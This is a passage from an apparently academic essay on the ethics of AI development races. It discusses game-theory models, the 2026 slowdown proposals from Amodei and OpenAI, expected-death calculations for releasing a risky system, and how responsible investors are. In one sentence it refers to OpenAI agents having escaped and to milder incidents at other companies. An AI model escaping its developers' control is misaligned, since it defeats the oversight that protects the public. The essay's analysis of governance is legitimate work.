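In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that slows down while its rival races does slightly worse than if it had raced too. If safety improved at nine tenths of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. With a constant risk of disaster, a hazard of 0.9 would then make racing unstable.

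A risk that counts as "low" in this model can be high in the ordinary sense. A constant hazard of 0.4 would fall below the first boundary in that example, although racing firms would face a one in three chance of disaster in each unit of time. Since they would never stop racing, disaster would be practically certain eventually. They race anyway because racing makes their profits grow faster than pacing does, and in this example the extra growth rate of 0.5 exceeds the hazard of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms that cared about the harm to other people would find it easier to slow down. A developer therefore cannot excuse racing by treating its incentives as fixed.

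Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if rivals find out soon enough. Letting outsiders see what a company is developing could shorten the delay.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also reaches a less gloomy result than Tan. It models two countries that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything, or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing is safe. If losing control would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning, each country does best to pause. If the harm would be smaller, the outcome may depend on whether they trust each other, or a country that is behind may race while the leader pauses. The two are most likely to race when they are almost level.

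The models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint can make everyone safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it often can. They concede that racing might make sense for a country certain that its opponent would race, but call that certainty implausible, partly because a country's behaviour affects its opponent's.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios reports that they said competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. On this view, the responsibility lies largely with governments, or with the companies as a group.

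Amodei gives individual companies more to do. His September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

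He also says that every leading developer should act as if OpenAI's escaped agents had been its own. Other companies, including Anthropic, had already had similar but milder incidents. His advice is a sensible response to luck. If two companies took much the same risks and only one had a serious accident, the other has just as much reason to change its practices, whether or not it is equally to blame.

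In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk could be very small if developers make the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

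If Amodei is right that developers control the odds, they bear more responsibility because of it. One of the ten marksmen can say that he took a one in ten chance he could not change, but a developer that takes a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe has to explain both why it took the chance and why it did not reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The developer also cannot treat an estimate of the risk as somebody else's forecast, because its own decisions, such as skipping a month of tests, would change the estimate.

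But showing that careful choices would reduce the risk does not show that anyone has reduced it enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make AI safe. Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract staff and customers and so push competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes competitors to build superintelligence faster, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

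Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. These steps show that a company can accept some delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but not that it could withstand a delay of a year.

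Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf thinks that evaluators without government power behind them would end up either wanting jobs at the company or unable to stand up to it. A proposal can be good even if it benefits the person who makes it, but Karpf has a point about enforcement, because a company that decides for itself whether it has been careful enough has a conflict of interest.

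OpenAI proposed a different plan on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows, and that developers would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

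Downes (2026), a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a rule that makes developers produce evidence before going further would put the burden of proof on them, as Häggström wants. But the limits would still be capability thresholds, and nobody would know whether the danger threshold lay above or below the next one. If developers raise the limits whenever they feel more confident, how well the plan works depends on the evidence behind their confidence.

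In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that companies should be liable, in proportion to their fault, for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI regulations. Under that rule, a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still crossed the danger threshold would owe nothing. The rule could hardly matter after the worst catastrophes, which is one reason to charge for the risk in advance.

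### One release and a rival six months behind

An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision depends on the rival. A developer has a finished system and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is past the danger threshold, in which case releasing it would kill all eight billion people. If the developer holds it back, researchers will make it completely safe in two years. Each year without such a system, six million people die whom it would have saved.

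A rival may release an equally capable system in six months. If nothing changes before then, that system will be dangerous in the same circumstances as one released now. Six months of safety research might instead halve the risk. The table compares holding the system back with releasing it now.

| What the developer believes about the rival | Pivot probability | Expected deaths from catastrophe avoided by waiting | Expected lives lost through delay |
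|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 1% | 80 million | 12 million |
| Certain to release, risk unchanged | 0 | 0 | 3 million |
| Certain to release, risk halved | 0.5% | 40 million | 3 million |
| 80% likely to release, risk unchanged | 0.2% | 16 million | 4.8 million |
| 80% likely to release, risk halved | 0.6% | 48 million | 4.8 million |

If the developer has no rival, the case for waiting is overwhelming. If a rival is certain to release the same system with the same risk, waiting can only postpone the catastrophe. A 1 per cent chance of giving everyone another six months is still worth 40 million years of life. But the three million people who would die because of the delay might each have lived another forty years, or 120 million years in all, so on these figures the developer should go ahead.

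That result is fragile. Waiting is clearly better if six months of research would halve the risk, even if the rival is certain to act. Waiting is also better if there is a one in five chance that the rival will not release its system. If the value of postponement is ignored, releasing the system would save more lives than it took only when the developer was about 96 per cent sure that the rival would release its own, and sure that nothing would improve in the meantime.

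As with the ruined reservoir, what the rival would have done affects whether the release was justified, but not who caused the deaths if the catastrophe happens.

Developers often argue that a rival is more careless than they are. Suppose the rival's system would carry a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. Releasing the safer system first makes everyone better off only if it stops the rival from releasing its system or leads the rival to make it safer. If the rival goes ahead regardless, the world faces the risks of both systems, and the chance of catastrophe is at least 2 per cent. The developer therefore needs evidence that its release would displace the rival's rather than prompt the rival to hurry.

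The figures are also calculated as if the rival's behaviour were fixed. In the range where Fudenberg and Koh find both racing and pacing stable, the rival's choice depends on what it expects the developer to do. A developer that has never offered to wait if its rival also waits cannot be very sure that the rival would refuse.

### Investors

Investors contribute to the danger less directly than developers, because their money matters only if it changes what a developer does. Training an advanced model has a minimum cost, which works like a threshold. If a training run costs $10 billion and the developer has $9.9 billion, another $100 million makes the run possible. If the developer already has $12 billion, the same sum makes no difference to that run, though it might help pay for the next one.

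Suppose a firm will close unless it gets $1 billion from an investor, and there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody else would provide the money if this investor declined. If the firm survives, it will release the system in the fourth row of the table, which has a pivot probability of 0.2 per cent. The investor's pivot probability is then 0.1 per cent, still half the developer's, which amounts to eight million expected deaths.

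A small purchase in a very large share offering is different. Suppose an AI company sells $80 billion of new shares to the public and someone buys $8,000 worth, a ten-millionth of the total.

That alone does not make the purchase harmless. If the offering raised the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points, it would cause eight million expected deaths. One purchase's share, a ten-millionth, would be 0.8 of a death, which is far too much harm for an $8,000 investment. As with Kagan's chickens, though, this average is the right figure only if one fewer purchase would, on average, leave the company with $8,000 less.

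When an offering has more buyers than shares, an investor who declines to buy does not reduce the money the company raises, because the banks sell the same shares to somebody else at the same price. If others would replace 99 per cent of any missing money, the expected effect in the example falls to 0.008 of a death. Anyone who buys shares later usually pays another shareholder, so the company receives nothing directly, although a higher share price makes it easier to raise money in future.

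Research on *divestment*, selling or refusing to buy shares on moral grounds, points to the same conclusion. In 1999 Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the boycott of companies operating in South Africa under apartheid had little visible effect on their share prices. Avoiding a whole industry may do more. In 2009 Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that many institutions avoided alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that shares in these companies earned higher returns. This suggests that the companies had a higher *cost of capital*, the return a company must offer to attract investors. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen later calculated that present-day divestment changes the cost of capital too little to greatly influence what companies build.

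Raising a company's financing costs can also backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing costs rose. An AI developer short of money might likewise cut its safety work first. But the evidence from polluters may not apply to AI developers, because training large models is the most dangerous part of their business and also among the most expensive, so a developer short of money might also train smaller ones.

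These studies mostly concern large companies with many possible investors, and provide little evidence about a young firm that depends on one or two. An investor's refusal, or the terms of an agreement, may decide whether such a firm survives. An investor who supplies $1 billion can insist on outside evaluators or a delay before release, but someone with $8,000 of shares can do little more than vote them.

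On Kutz's view, people can be accountable for what they intentionally take part in, so an investor may be accountable even if their money makes no difference. This applies more clearly to someone who funds a company so that it can build superintelligence as fast as possible than to someone whose pension fund owns a few shares. The small shareholder still profits if the gamble succeeds, and so has a reason to care how the company handles the risks.
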